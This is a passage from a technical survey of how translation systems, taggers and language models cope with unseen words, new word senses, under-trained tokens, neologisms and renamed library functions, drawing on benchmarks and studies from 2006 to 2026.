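They illustrate it with three phrases. "Don't buy" occurs in reviews from both domains, "fascinating" only in the source and "works well" only in the target. In unlabelled target reviews, "works well" tends to occur where "don't buy" does not, so the projection places the two phrases at opposite ends of one direction. The model learns from labelled source reviews that "don't buy" is negative. Because the two phrases share one weight with opposite signs, "works well" must then be positive.

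The predictor has the form

w_t · Π_t x + w_s · Π_s x_source

where Π_t and Π_s are the target and source projections. The second term may look useless, because source-only features never occur in the target. It is there to keep the other weights honest during training. If the model could not give "fascinating" any credit for a good review, it would give too much to whatever shared words happened to be nearby. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tried discarding the source-only features, and it never helped in any of their experiments.

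Two assumptions support the method. One is that a single set of weights would suit both domains, which their own test found to be roughly true for these data. The other is that the projections lose little of the information needed for the prediction. Under these assumptions, the weights that are best on the source are also best on the target if

Π_t X_both = Π_t X_t

where X_t is the space of all target inputs and X_both is the part of it that also occurs in the source. In words, the shared features must reach every direction that remains after the target projection. If kitchen reviews vary in 100 directions after projection and the shared words reach only 90 of them, the weights for the other ten stay undetermined, however many book reviews the developer collects. A target-only word that goes with no shared word is in that position. On the other hand, two domains can look very different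 by the usual statistical measures and still satisfy the condition.

Reaching a direction is not the same as reaching it often. For n training examples, Blitzer, Foster and Kakade show that the expected error above the best possible is at most

(1/n) · Σᵢ 1/λᵢ

where λᵢ measures how much the source data vary in the i-th target direction, on a scale where the target data vary by 1. (The formula also assumes limited noise in the labels.) A direction with λ = 0.01 needs a hundred times as many examples as one with λ = 1 to contribute equally little error. At λ = 0 the bound is infinite.

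They tested the method on predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and on tagging with the same move from the Journal to biomedical text. Eight of the twelve pairs of product types, such as books and kitchen appliances, share little vocabulary, and on all eight the method clearly beat a model trained on the source alone. It also reduced tagging errors in both directions, but the 2006 tagger was still much more accurate, which they attributed to its richer features.

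They also measured the share of the weight vector's squared length, after projection, that comes from target-only features. This share is zero for an ordinary source-trained model, but with the coupled method it was 9.5% on average for reviews and 32% for tagging. After training on book reviews alone, the coupled method gave strong positive weights to "works great" and "super easy" and strong negative ones to "broke" and "bad quality". It also gave negative weights to "warranty" and "coffeemaker", which are not judgements. The method learns which words occur together, and complaints presumably mention warranties more often.

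### Why reweighting the training examples does not help

Reweighting the training examples, the usual correction for covariate shift, cannot set the weight of an unseen word. The word's feature value is zero in every training example, and it stays zero whatever factor multiplies it. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tried a reweighting method on the product reviews and found no consistent improvement.

Blitzer, Foster and Kakade report that Jiang and Zhai's 2007 reweighting experiments did no better than the unadapted tagger, but Schnabel reports that Jiang and Zhai gained 1.2% after adding information from unlabelled target text. Both accounts can be true if the gain came from the target text and not from the weights on the source examples.

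Reweighting can still help indirectly, by improving the weights of the shared features that a tagger falls back on. Schnabel trained a classifier for unknown words only on long words from the Journal, because the contexts of long words resemble those of unknown words more closely. Largely because of this selection, the results on unknown biomedical words were about 10% better than any published before. The new words still had no weights of their own, but the classifier tagged them more accurately from their endings and neighbours.

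### Names

Named-entity recognition systems mark the names in a text and classify them, usually as people, places or organisations. New names appear all the time, so these systems encounter unseen words even without a change of domain. Augenstein and colleagues tested three such systems on news, broadcasts, telephone calls, weblogs and tweets. The share of test names absent from the corresponding training data ranged from 35.1% in one news collection to 93.1% in a small collection of tweets.

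They scored the systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of marked names that are right) with recall (the share of real names the system finds). All three did worse on unseen names, mainly because they missed more of them. The difference was 36 points for Stanford NER, a widely used system with many features for spelling and context, 29 for CRFSuite, a basic one, and 22 for SENNA. SENNA represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, and its developers had trained these for seven weeks on Wikipedia and news. Many names missing from the labelled data were therefore not new to SENNA. Its difference was also smaller partly because it did worse than Stanford NER on seen names in many of the collections.

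For comparison, Augenstein and colleagues built a program that only memorises. It gives each name the label it had most often in the training data and finds no names that were absent from that data. The real systems did well where this program did well, both inside and outside the training domain. This suggests much of their success came from recognising names that appeared in the training data.

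They also trained the systems on one large news collection and tested them on all the others. Average F1 fell from 53.76 to 47.73 on unseen names, and much further on seen names, from 76.74 to 56.10. (The paper's averages cannot all have the same basis, because the three differences above average 29 points, while the starting scores here for seen and unseen names differ by only 23.) Unfamiliar names are therefore only part of the problem in a new domain, where the words around familiar names and the annotators' rules about what counts as a name also change.

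Two of the collections show how results vary when systems rely on spelling and context to recognize unseen names. In one set of broadcast news transcripts, all the names were in lower case, and a classifier trained on capitalized names had an F1 of zero. In a news collection full of cricket reports, the systems did slightly better on unseen names than on seen ones, because cricketers' names occur in such regular contexts that having seen them in training makes little difference.

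### Pretraining as a larger version of pivots

In structural correspondence learning, a pivot predictor predicts, for example, whether the next word is *required*. Huang and colleagues point out that this is essentially language modelling, the task of predicting words from their context. A language model does this for its whole vocabulary instead of a few thousand chosen pivots, and it learns its internal features directly instead of compressing separate predictors afterwards. In pretraining, a developer trains such a model on a large amount of unlabelled text before training it further on labelled examples. The labelled examples then determine the weights on the internal features, much as they determine v on θx in structural correspondence learning. The model can apply those weights to a word that is absent from the labelled data if the word's contexts during pretraining gave it internal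 features similar to those of familiar words.

Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of statistical language model, all much smaller than current neural ones, on the same biomedical tagging test.

| Features | Errors on all words (%) | Errors on unseen words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 11.7 | 32.7 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 11.1 | 28.0 |
| Counts of short word sequences | 11.7 | 32.2 |
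| The same kind of counts, from web text | 6.9 | 24.4 |
| Their best language model | 6.2 | 21.3 |

The web counts came from several orders of magnitude more text than the other features, and the extra text made a poor method almost as good as the best one. Accuracy on unseen words also rose steadily as the other models received more unlabelled text, with no sign of levelling off.

Unseen words remained harder than known ones. They made up 23% of the test, and the best model got 21.3% of them wrong, so they caused about 4.9 of its 6.2 points of error, or roughly four fifths. With traditional features, their share was under two thirds. The share rose because errors on known words fell even faster. Features learned from context probably helped there too, since they also help with familiar words in unfamiliar uses.

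A recent test on Sanskrit shows that pretraining can help a lot with unseen words, but its effect is hard to interpret. In *Padārtha*, Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) labelled the names in the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient Indian epic, and kept 5,000 verses for testing. They chose verses with rare names, so half the names in the test had forms that never occurred in the training verses. A known name with a new grammatical ending counts as unseen, and Sanskrit has many endings. The table shows the percentage of names that each model found and assigned to the correct one of five broad classes.

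| Model | Use of the training verses | Seen names (%) | Unseen names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tagger, no pretraining | training | 71.9 | 8.8 |
| MuRIL, pretrained on Indian languages | further training | 80.6 | 24.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | five examples in the prompt | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | further training | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | five examples in the prompt | 86.3 | 67.2 |

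The two rows for Gemma, an open model from Google, are the most informative. Further training on more than 68,000 verses raised its recall on seen names by almost 18 points and on unseen names by less than one. The two versions also marked the names differently, so the training may not account for all of the difference. Still, we would expect this result if labelled examples mainly teach a model about the names they contain.

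Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model from Google, did far better on unseen names with no further training. Part of the improvement came from marking more words as names, which lowered its precision to 66%, compared with 79% for the models with further training. Sarkar and colleagues also note that the epic is publicly available and may have been in Gemini's pretraining data. If so, many of the names were missing from the labelled verses but not from Gemini's pretraining, and the 67.2% reflects both prior knowledge of the names and an ability to recognise new ones.

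*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tries to separate these two. If models had memorised names together with their labels, they should recognise those names well from a few examples in the prompt, but the eight models in the study did much worse that way than after further training. In another test, arbitrary symbols replaced the class names, and the models could learn what the symbols meant from the training examples. The study concludes that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. This is convincing for labels, but a model can know from pretraining that a name belongs to a city without having memorised any label for it, and that knowledge would help with names missing from the labelled data.

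Models learn some names much better than others. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce a name exactly from their internal representation of it, without any surrounding text. The best model reproduced up to 65% of the names. Success depended mainly on how often the name occurred in a large collection of pretraining text, and much less on how many pieces the model split it into. A model trained on billions of words can therefore have learned almost nothing about a new drug or a minor character in an epic.

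## New words in models that split words into pieces

A current language model can accept practically any word as input, even a drug name coined last week. A program called a tokenizer splits the input into subword tokens, which are pieces of text ranging from single characters to whole words, using a fixed list. The list includes the smallest units, so the tokenizer can split any string. It would split "Voie(s)", which the phrase-based translation system could only copy, into a few familiar pieces. But the model may still have learned little or nothing about what those pieces mean together.

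### Byte-pair encoding on three words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the algorithm first splits a collection of text into bytes, which for plain English letters are the same as characters. It then merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, adds that to its list of tokens, and repeats the process until the list is as long as the developer wants. It never merges tokens across a space.

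Suppose the whole collection consists of "the" nine times, "then" four times and "hen" three times. The pair "h" and "e" occurs 16 times, more often than "t" and "h" (13) or "e" and "n" (7), so it merges first.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 16 | he | t·he, t·he·n, he·n |
| 2 | t + he | 13 | the | the, the·n, he·n |
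| 3 | the + n | 4 | then | the, then, he·n |
| 4 | he + n | 3 | hen | the, then, hen |

The tokenizer splits a new text by starting from single bytes and applying the same merges in the same order. "Then" becomes one token. "Heparin", a blood thinner, becomes six: "he", "p", "a", "r", "i" and "n". "Ethene", a gas, becomes "e", "then" and "e", even though the word "then" is unrelated to the gas.

Real token lists contain tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, but they favour frequent strings in the same way. A model therefore tends to split a rare technical word into many pieces that reveal little about its meaning. The word also has few training examples, so it is hard to tell whether the splitting or the lack of examples causes a mistake.

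The example has another fault. After step 4, every word in the collection is a single token, so "he" no longer occurs anywhere, but it stays in the list. A model trained on this text would get no training on "he", which is the first piece of "heparin".

Some new words have neither problem. "Doom" and "scrolling" are ordinary words with plenty of training examples, but a model whose training data end in 2018 has no examples of people using "doomscrolling" for the habit of reading bad news for hours.

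### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

Real models also have stranded tokens like "he". The token list of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 includes "TheNitrome", a fragment of the user name "TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained. Developers usually build the token list from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on, and a string can be common in one and almost absent from the other. In StarCoder2, a model for program code, Land and Bartolo traced several tokens about Swiss German dialects to a single file of solutions to a word game.

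They found these tokens by inspecting the model's weights. Each token has an embedding, also called its input vector. If a token never occurs in training, the examples never change its vector, for the same reason that an unseen word gets no weight. In many models a penalty on large weights still shrinks the vector a little at every step, so after t steps it has become

v_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · v₀

where v₀ is the starting value, η the size of a training step and λ the strength of the penalty. Vectors close to zero are therefore suspicious. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and training pushes the vectors of all tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction. For those models, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each vector pointed that way. They took the most suspicious 2% of each list and prompted the model to repeat each token. If its probability stayed below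 1% in every prompt, they counted the token as confirmed.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the list. The number depended heavily on whether the list suited the training text. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same collection of text used to build its token list, and only 10 of its 993 candidates were confirmed. OLMo v1.7 uses the same list but was trained on different text, and it had 178 confirmed tokens. Both models split words identically, so the splitting cannot explain the difference.

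In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a fault. When the question contained "fort awesome", a model correctly described a library of icons. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a single faulty token, and the model described a game about building forts. Their definition of a faulty token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. They count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, 12% to 20% of the list is faulty in the ten models they tested. But a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise uses correctly, so these percentages do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024.

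Tang and colleagues left the model unchanged and searched for the best sequence of other tokens to spell the same text as each faulty token. They made the replacement only where the faulty token occurred. On average this fixed 85% of faulty tokens, without damaging any normal token. The more obvious method, deleting the merge that produced the faulty token, fixed only 37% in one model and 41% in another, and it broke many good tokens. For example, "Rastructure" is faulty, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and it then failed the tests too.

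The replacements were chosen by testing them on repetition, spelling and counting, which are also the skills used to measure success, so other tasks are a better test of the benefit. On exact copying, code completion and questions about names, average accuracy on inputs with faulty tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Several smaller pieces worked better than a single faulty token here because the model had learned the smaller pieces properly.

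### NEO-BENCH

Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, tested words that were new when many of their models were trained. Their benchmark, NEO-BENCH, contains 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023, of three kinds:

- **Lexical:** 1,092 new terms for new concepts, such as "long covid".
- **Morphological:** 1,196 blends and combinations of existing pieces, such as "doomscrolling".
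- **Semantic:** 217 old forms with a new meaning, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel car parked in a charging space for electric cars.

The models had to translate sentences with these words into Chinese, choose the right word for a gap and write definitions. Human judges compared translations of 100 sentences containing a new word with translations of nearly identical sentences containing a familiar one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services translated 34% to 47% of the sentences correctly with the new word and 67% to 73% with the familiar one. One system translated "doomscrolling" as a Chinese phrase meaning roughly "doom rolling".

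The difficulty was only partly due to how recent the words were, since the systems also did worse on new words from before 2020 than on the familiar replacements. GPT-4 correctly translated only 53% of the sentences whose new word it had handled correctly in the gap and definition tests. Translating a new word often requires a paraphrase, because the other language may have no word for it yet.

The fourth task measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

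exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues filled a gap in a passage with the new word, with a familiar substitute and with each of 5,000 common words, then ranked the results from least to most unexpected. The new words had an average rank of 463 and the familiar substitutes 45.

Lexical words had the highest perplexity and the shortest pieces, at 2.36 characters per token, against 2.98 for blends and 3.24 for semantic words, which are old forms with new meanings. Yet the models defined and translated lexical words best, which suggests that splitting did not do most of the harm. Semantic words had the lowest perplexity but the fewest correct definitions and translations, because models kept giving the usual meaning. An unusual sequence of tokens evidently raises perplexity without making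 a text harder for a model to understand. However, the kinds of words also differ in other ways, such as how common they are. "Long covid" was soon widely used in newspapers, while many of the blends were rare.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the NEO-BENCH words are now years old, so many of them are probably in current models' training data. Recent tests in Korean and Chinese use newer words and newer models. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 Korean words by their earliest known use and compared words from before and after each model's cutoff, the date when its training data end. The table shows the percentage of words each model defined correctly.

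| Model and cutoff | Word alone, older than cutoff | Word alone, newer | With one sentence, older | With one sentence, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 22.1 | 7.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, January 2025 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, January 2026 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, February 2026 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |

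Few words date from after the newest models' cutoffs (82 for GPT-5.6 Sol), and only some of the words come with an example sentence. The differences between models are therefore uncertain, but the drop after the cutoff is large for all of them. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings or with reasoning off, and partly correct definitions counted as wrong.

A model can sometimes define a word newer than its training data because the word's pieces reveal its meaning. Among words from before the cutoff that describe official or institutional matters, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 62% of those whose form makes the meaning clear and 8% of those whose form does not. Blends and abbreviations were among the hardest words because they drop the syllables that would have shown the meaning.

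The cutoff is also less sharp than the table suggests. The five models that Kim and colleagues followed year by year defined only 13% to 30% of the words from the year of their own cutoff. People had written little about those words by then. Among words of the same age, those with more mentions in a large Korean text collection were easier to define. Older words were also easier, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the number of mentions.

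Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *KoNeoBench*, using 1,785 Korean words that appeared in news from 2020 on. The models averaged only about 30 to 50 points out of 100 on most tasks, though most of the models came out between 2024 and 2026, when many of the words were already in print. Lee and colleagues suggest that the words' rarity also contributes to the low scores.

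*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese internet expressions. Kimi-K2.5, from a Chinese company, defined 67.7% of them and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. The results show how much the training domain can matter, though they do not separate expressions by training cutoff. The difference was largest for characters that writers split into their components, where Kimi-K2.5 scored 82.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 21.7%, but there were only 23 of these. Old words with new meanings were no harder for GPT-5.1 than new words, in contrast to the NEO-BENCH results.

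### Functions newer than the training data

Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions, whose developers add, rename and remove functions in every major release. A model that writes code has no examples of a function added after its training cutoff. For a renamed function, it may have thousands of examples of the old name, which competes with the new one as "fashion" competed with "method" in the drug leaflets.

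*LibEvoBench* (2026) compares functions that stayed the same across library versions with functions that changed. For models with a cutoff in the middle of the period covered, scores on changing functions fell by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Scores on stable functions stayed flat, which makes it less likely that newer releases were harder for some unrelated reason.

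GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the benchmark, but they still did worse on the changing functions, and the newer the release, the worse they did. The study attributes the decline to there being less code that used the newer versions when the models were trained. Three sizes of Qwen3.5, all trained on the same data, had different overall scores but declined at almost the same rate, so a larger model writes better code in general but loses about as much on recent functions. The Korean results also fit this explanation, because a word or function can be older than the cutoff and still have very few examples in the training data.

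Old releases can cause the reverse problem. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which the program must run on an older release, where a function's current name may not exist yet. Training on more recent code would not help with these tasks.

### The split or the missing examples

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues tested how the split alone affects models on familiar text. They cut the questions from 20 standard tests into random pieces smaller than the normal ones, or into single characters, without changing the words or the models. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

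| Model | Random pieces (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

OLMo's scores fell considerably, so unusual splits do harm performance. But every word in the question was split unusually, and a single rare word in an otherwise normal sentence should lower scores less. Lucky guesses do not explain how much of their scores the models kept, since they kept slightly more when they had to write their own answers than on multiple-choice questions.

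In some tasks, smaller or different pieces even helped. Llama identified what program code did in 82.9% of cases when it received the code as single characters, up from 68.6%. Its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when it received the digits in groups of three, counted from the right.

All three models in the table were trained to follow instructions. Models without that training often interpreted the question correctly but answered in garbled spelling, apparently because they treated the unusual pieces as misspellings and continued in the same style. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness also differs between languages, so results for English may overstate robustness in other languages.

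The experiment shows that a model can recognise a word it knows from unusual pieces, but not whether a model learns a new word more slowly when the word is always split. If splitting does slow learning, a hospital might benefit from adding "heparin" to the token list. The new token would shorten the input, but its vector would start untrained, so the developer would also have to train the model on enough text about heparin.

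Rakuten 7B's developers did something like this for Japanese when they extended a Mistral model's token list from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens and continued its training. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 under-trained tokens in it, not many more than the 53 in a Mistral model with the shorter list. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, which extends an OpenAI list to about 150,000 tokens, had 2,450. Extending a list is evidently safe only if the training text uses the new tokens often enough. These counts do not show whether a special list makes a model more accurate in its domain. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model on the same text with and without the added tokens.

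On the present evidence, missing examples cause most of the harm. Models keep most of their ability when only the split changes, and the same token list works well or badly depending on the training text. A single under-trained token works worse than several well-trained ones. In the earlier test of reproducing names exactly, frequency mattered much more than the number of pieces. In the Korean results, one example sentence nearly tripled the share of new words that commercial models could define, although the sentence did not change how the tokenizer split the word.

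### What a sentence, a definition or a search repairs

An example sentence does not always reveal what a word means. Kim and colleagues found that when models were given a sentence for new words they had failed to define without one, they defined 25.8% correctly. For words they could not define, the models still chose the right word to fill a gap in 85.9% of cases, but they could also do this by ruling out the other options.

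Web search helped more than an example sentence. On 53 words newer than its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 23% from the word alone, 42% with an example sentence and 70% with search. On a similar set, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 11% to 42% and then 65%. Some of these searches presumably found a ready-made definition that the model only had to restate. The search test included 46 words that were new to all three models, and no model correctly defined nine of them even with search. For two of those nine, at least one model had given a correct definition when shown an example sentence.

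A model can still be wrong about a word when the prompt defines it correctly. Kim and colleagues asked the commercial models how speakers had formed each word, for example by blending or abbreviation. Supplying the definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words newer than the cutoff but by only 3.3 points for older ones. The researchers suspect that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because the two groups contain different words.

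The same question arises when a library function is renamed and the model already knows the old name well. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* cites an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, in which retrieving the documentation for the right version could improve results. But a model may ignore the documentation, or try to use the new function and get its parameters wrong. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) therefore describes each change in the prompt and checks separately whether the code tries to use the new function and whether it runs on the version that introduced the change.

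## Known words with new meanings

A program can find unseen words by checking its vocabulary, but that check misses new senses of words that are already in the vocabulary and have translations. In Canadian parliamentary debates, the French word "rapport" means "report" and never "ratio". In scientific abstracts, it means "ratio" about twelve times as often as "report". A system trained on the debates will still translate it as "report" in the abstracts, and nothing in the output will mark that translation as doubtful.

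Carpuat, Daumé and colleagues (2013) give this example in *SenseSpotting*. Several of them had helped count the SENSE errors in the parliamentary system, and they now tried to detect the words that caused those errors before anyone had translated the text.

### Spotting a new sense

A detector needs examples of words in new senses, and paying experts to label them is slow and expensive. Carpuat and colleagues obtained the labels from existing translations instead:

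1. They aligned the French and English debates word by word and listed every English translation of each French word. These were the known senses.
2. They aligned a smaller set of translated sentences from the new domain, which showed how the translator had rendered each French word there.
3. If that translation was not on the list, they labelled the occurrence as a new sense.

The detector's only input from the new domain is French text. Some clues concern the word in general, such as whether it has become more frequent or how many of the short phrases around it never occurred in the debates. Another clue is a change of topic. "Enceinte" can mean "wall" or "pregnant", and if it starts to appear in texts about babies and children, it probably has the second meaning.

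Other clues concern a single occurrence. For these, a separate classifier chose among the known translations from the surrounding words. If the word has a familiar sense, one translation should get most of the probability. If the sense is new, none should fit well and the probability should spread out. Entropy measures that spread:

−Σₜ p(t) · log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of translation t. It is zero when one translation has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely.

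Carpuat and colleagues scored the detector by F-measure, the same quantity as the F1 used for names. With P for precision and R for recall, it is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A high F-measure requires both high precision and high recall. But a detector that marks every occurrence as a new sense has perfect recall, and if half of all occurrences are new senses, its F-measure is about two thirds. The table therefore includes this trivial strategy for comparison. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random new-sense occurrence above a random known-sense one, which is 50% for guessing.

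| Text | New senses (% of occurrences) | F, marking everything | F, detector | AUC, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug leaflets | 52.0 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Science abstracts | 24.3 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 |
| Subtitles | 43.4 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 69.3 |

The detector never had labels for any of the words on which it was tested. The paper's abstract claims F-measures of up to 80% under this condition, but the full detector's best score on this task was 71.6%, and removing some of its clues raised that only to 73.4%. The paper does report 80.6% for a related task, deciding whether a word has a different sense from its most frequent one in the debates, but marking everything as different scored 82.2% on that task.

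The method looks better when judged by AUC, which is well above 50% in all three domains. On science abstracts, one group of clues, which measured how predictable the word was from the two words before it, did as well as all the clues together. The detector also worked to some extent without translated text from the new domain. When it was trained on only the other two domains, its AUC was 72.2% on leaflets and 60.1% on subtitles, and did not fall on science.

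The shares of new senses in the table are much higher than in ordinary text because the researchers picked about 450 words that were likely to change meaning. Their labels also miss any new sense that English expresses with the same word as the old one. For example, "fenêtre" is "window" both on a house and on a screen, so a system can translate the new sense correctly without distinguishing it from the old one.

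### Negative words in company reports

Finance has a well-documented case that involves no translation. Researchers had been measuring the tone of business documents by counting negative words, often with a list that Harvard researchers had developed for psychology and sociology. Such a list is a linear scorer that gives each listed word a weight of one and every other word a weight of zero. Because each word has a single number, a change in its meaning can show up only as a wrong weight.

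Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked the Harvard list of negative words against 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. By their classification, 73.8% of the matches were words that are not typically negative in finance. "Tax", "costs", "capital" and "liabilities" were among the most frequent. In everyday speech a liability is a handicap, but in accounting it is a sum that a company owes, and balance sheets routinely list liabilities. "Vice" usually appeared in "vice president".

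Some of these words also made the negative word count depend on a company's industry. "Mine" made up over a quarter of the words counted as negative in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" was commonly counted in drug companies' reports. A researcher who found that "negative" reports preceded some event might have found only that the event was common in mining.

To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald counted every word in the reports and examined those that occurred in at least 5% of them. They kept a word if its most likely use in a financial document was negative, and added its other grammatical forms. The resulting list has 2,337 words. Just under half are also on the version of the Harvard list that includes grammatical forms. The rest include "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". They decided against using share prices to choose the words, because that would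 have produced a short list that managers could learn to avoid.

They then compared the proportion of words from each list in a report with the company's share returns, relative to the market, over the four days from the report's filing. A higher proportion of words from the new list was associated with lower returns (t = −2.64, where values beyond about ±2 are statistically significant). The relation for the Harvard list was not statistically significant (t = −1.35).

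The advantage disappeared when they weighted the words. If a word occurs tf times in a report, a is the average word count in that report, N the number of reports and df the number that contain the word, its weighted count is

(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) · log(N/df)

The last factor is about 0.1 for a word in 90% of the reports and 4.6 for a word in 1% of them. With these weights, both lists were significantly related to returns, at t = −3.16 for Harvard and −3.11 for the new list. Most of the error must therefore have come from a few very common words. Weighting nearly removes the effect of "tax" without anyone having to know what it means in a company report, but it also reduces the effect of "loss", which is common and negative. Even with company size and other controls, the weighted models explained less than 3% of the variation in returns.

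Other general lists have the same problem. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), Loughran and McDonald estimated that a program called Diction misclassified about 83% of the words it counted as optimistic in company reports and 70% of those it counted as pessimistic. In *The colour of finance words* (2022), García, Hu and Rohrer used share prices to choose the words, and their lists predicted price movements better than the 2011 list. Their lists also include pairs of neighbouring words, which can clarify a meaning that is ambiguous from one word alone.

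### How context selects a meaning

Current language models use far more context than a pair of words. A model starts with the same vector for "liability" in every sentence. Each layer then adds information from the other tokens, which in simplified form is

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · V hⱼ

where hᵢ is the vector of token i, V is a learned matrix and aᵢⱼ is the share that token j contributes. The model computes these shares from the vectors themselves. After several layers, "liability" in "deferred tax liability" has a different vector from "liability" in "a liability to the team", and the output weights can treat the two differently. Researchers call these vectors contextual representations.

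The frequent sense can still win. Let s be a specialist sense, e the everyday sense and c the surrounding words. By the rules of probability,

p(s | c) / p(e | c) = p(s) / p(e) · p(c | s) / p(c | e)

Training a network to predict text rewards answers that agree with this calculation, although the network does not carry it out explicitly. Suppose a word is used in its everyday sense 999 times for each specialist use. If the context is 50 times as likely with the specialist sense as with the everyday one, the everyday sense is still about 20 times as probable. If the context is 5,000 times as likely, the specialist sense becomes about 5 times as probable. If the specialist sense never occurred in training, its estimated p(s) may be so close to zero that ordinary context clues will not make it the more probable sense.

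Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *FGraDA*, trained a neural translation system on 9 million general Chinese-English sentence pairs and tested it on talks from four technology conferences. The Chinese word "卡" usually means "card", but in networking it means "stutter". In one sentence, the left side stutters and the right side runs smoothly, but the system translated the stuttering as "a lot of relative cards", despite the neighbouring word for "smooth".

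The system still made that mistake after Zhu and colleagues adapted it by continuing its training on sentences from relevant Wikipedia pages and pushing it to use a small dictionary of terms for each conference. Before adaptation, it translated 57.8% to 65.9% of the dictionary terms correctly, depending on the conference. Afterwards, it translated 87.8% correctly in networking but only 63.1% to 65.8% in the other three. Pushing harder for the dictionary's translations produced more of them but made the sentences worse overall. The dictionaries also contain rare terms such as "LiDAR", so these percentages do not measure new senses alone. Even the mistranslation of "卡" may be a SCORE error, since 9 million sentence pairs could well include its other meanings.

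*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested more directly when frequency determines which sense of a word a model chooses. "May" can express permission or possibility, and "must" can express an obligation or a conclusion. The larger models trained on general text favoured the more common sense, but only when the test sentences lacked context that would show which sense was meant. The formula predicts this pattern, although the study covers two very common words whose senses all occur in ordinary text.

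Current models are good at choosing a word's meaning from a list of known senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a word in context and a list of its dictionary senses. The best model reached 95.6% on a test whose labels experts had corrected. Specialised systems had stayed at around 79% to 83% for years on an older version with more labelling errors. Philippov and colleagues call their figures a ceiling, because the list always includes the right answer. When a word gains a new sense, a model has not learned that sense and has no list to choose from. In NEO-BENCH, models tended to give old words their usual meanings when the new ones were needed.

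### Redefined words in contracts

Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings, usually in a definitions clause many pages from where the word appears. One distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" only for the names in an attached exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit. The model answered incorrectly when given only the clause and correctly when also given the definition.

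To compare familiar and unfamiliar words, they also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Common word, new meaning | Invented word | Common word, usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2 | 25.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5 | 12.7 | 4.2 |

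GPT-6 Astra made almost three times as many errors on familiar words with new meanings as on invented words. An invented word has no usual meaning, so the model presumably relies on the passage. Some of the errors are hardly the model's fault, since a careful human reader without the definition could make them too. Models also wrote the questions and answer keys. When two other models checked a sample against the sources, both supported 18 of 20 keys for the invented vocabularies but only 13 of 20 for the contracts.

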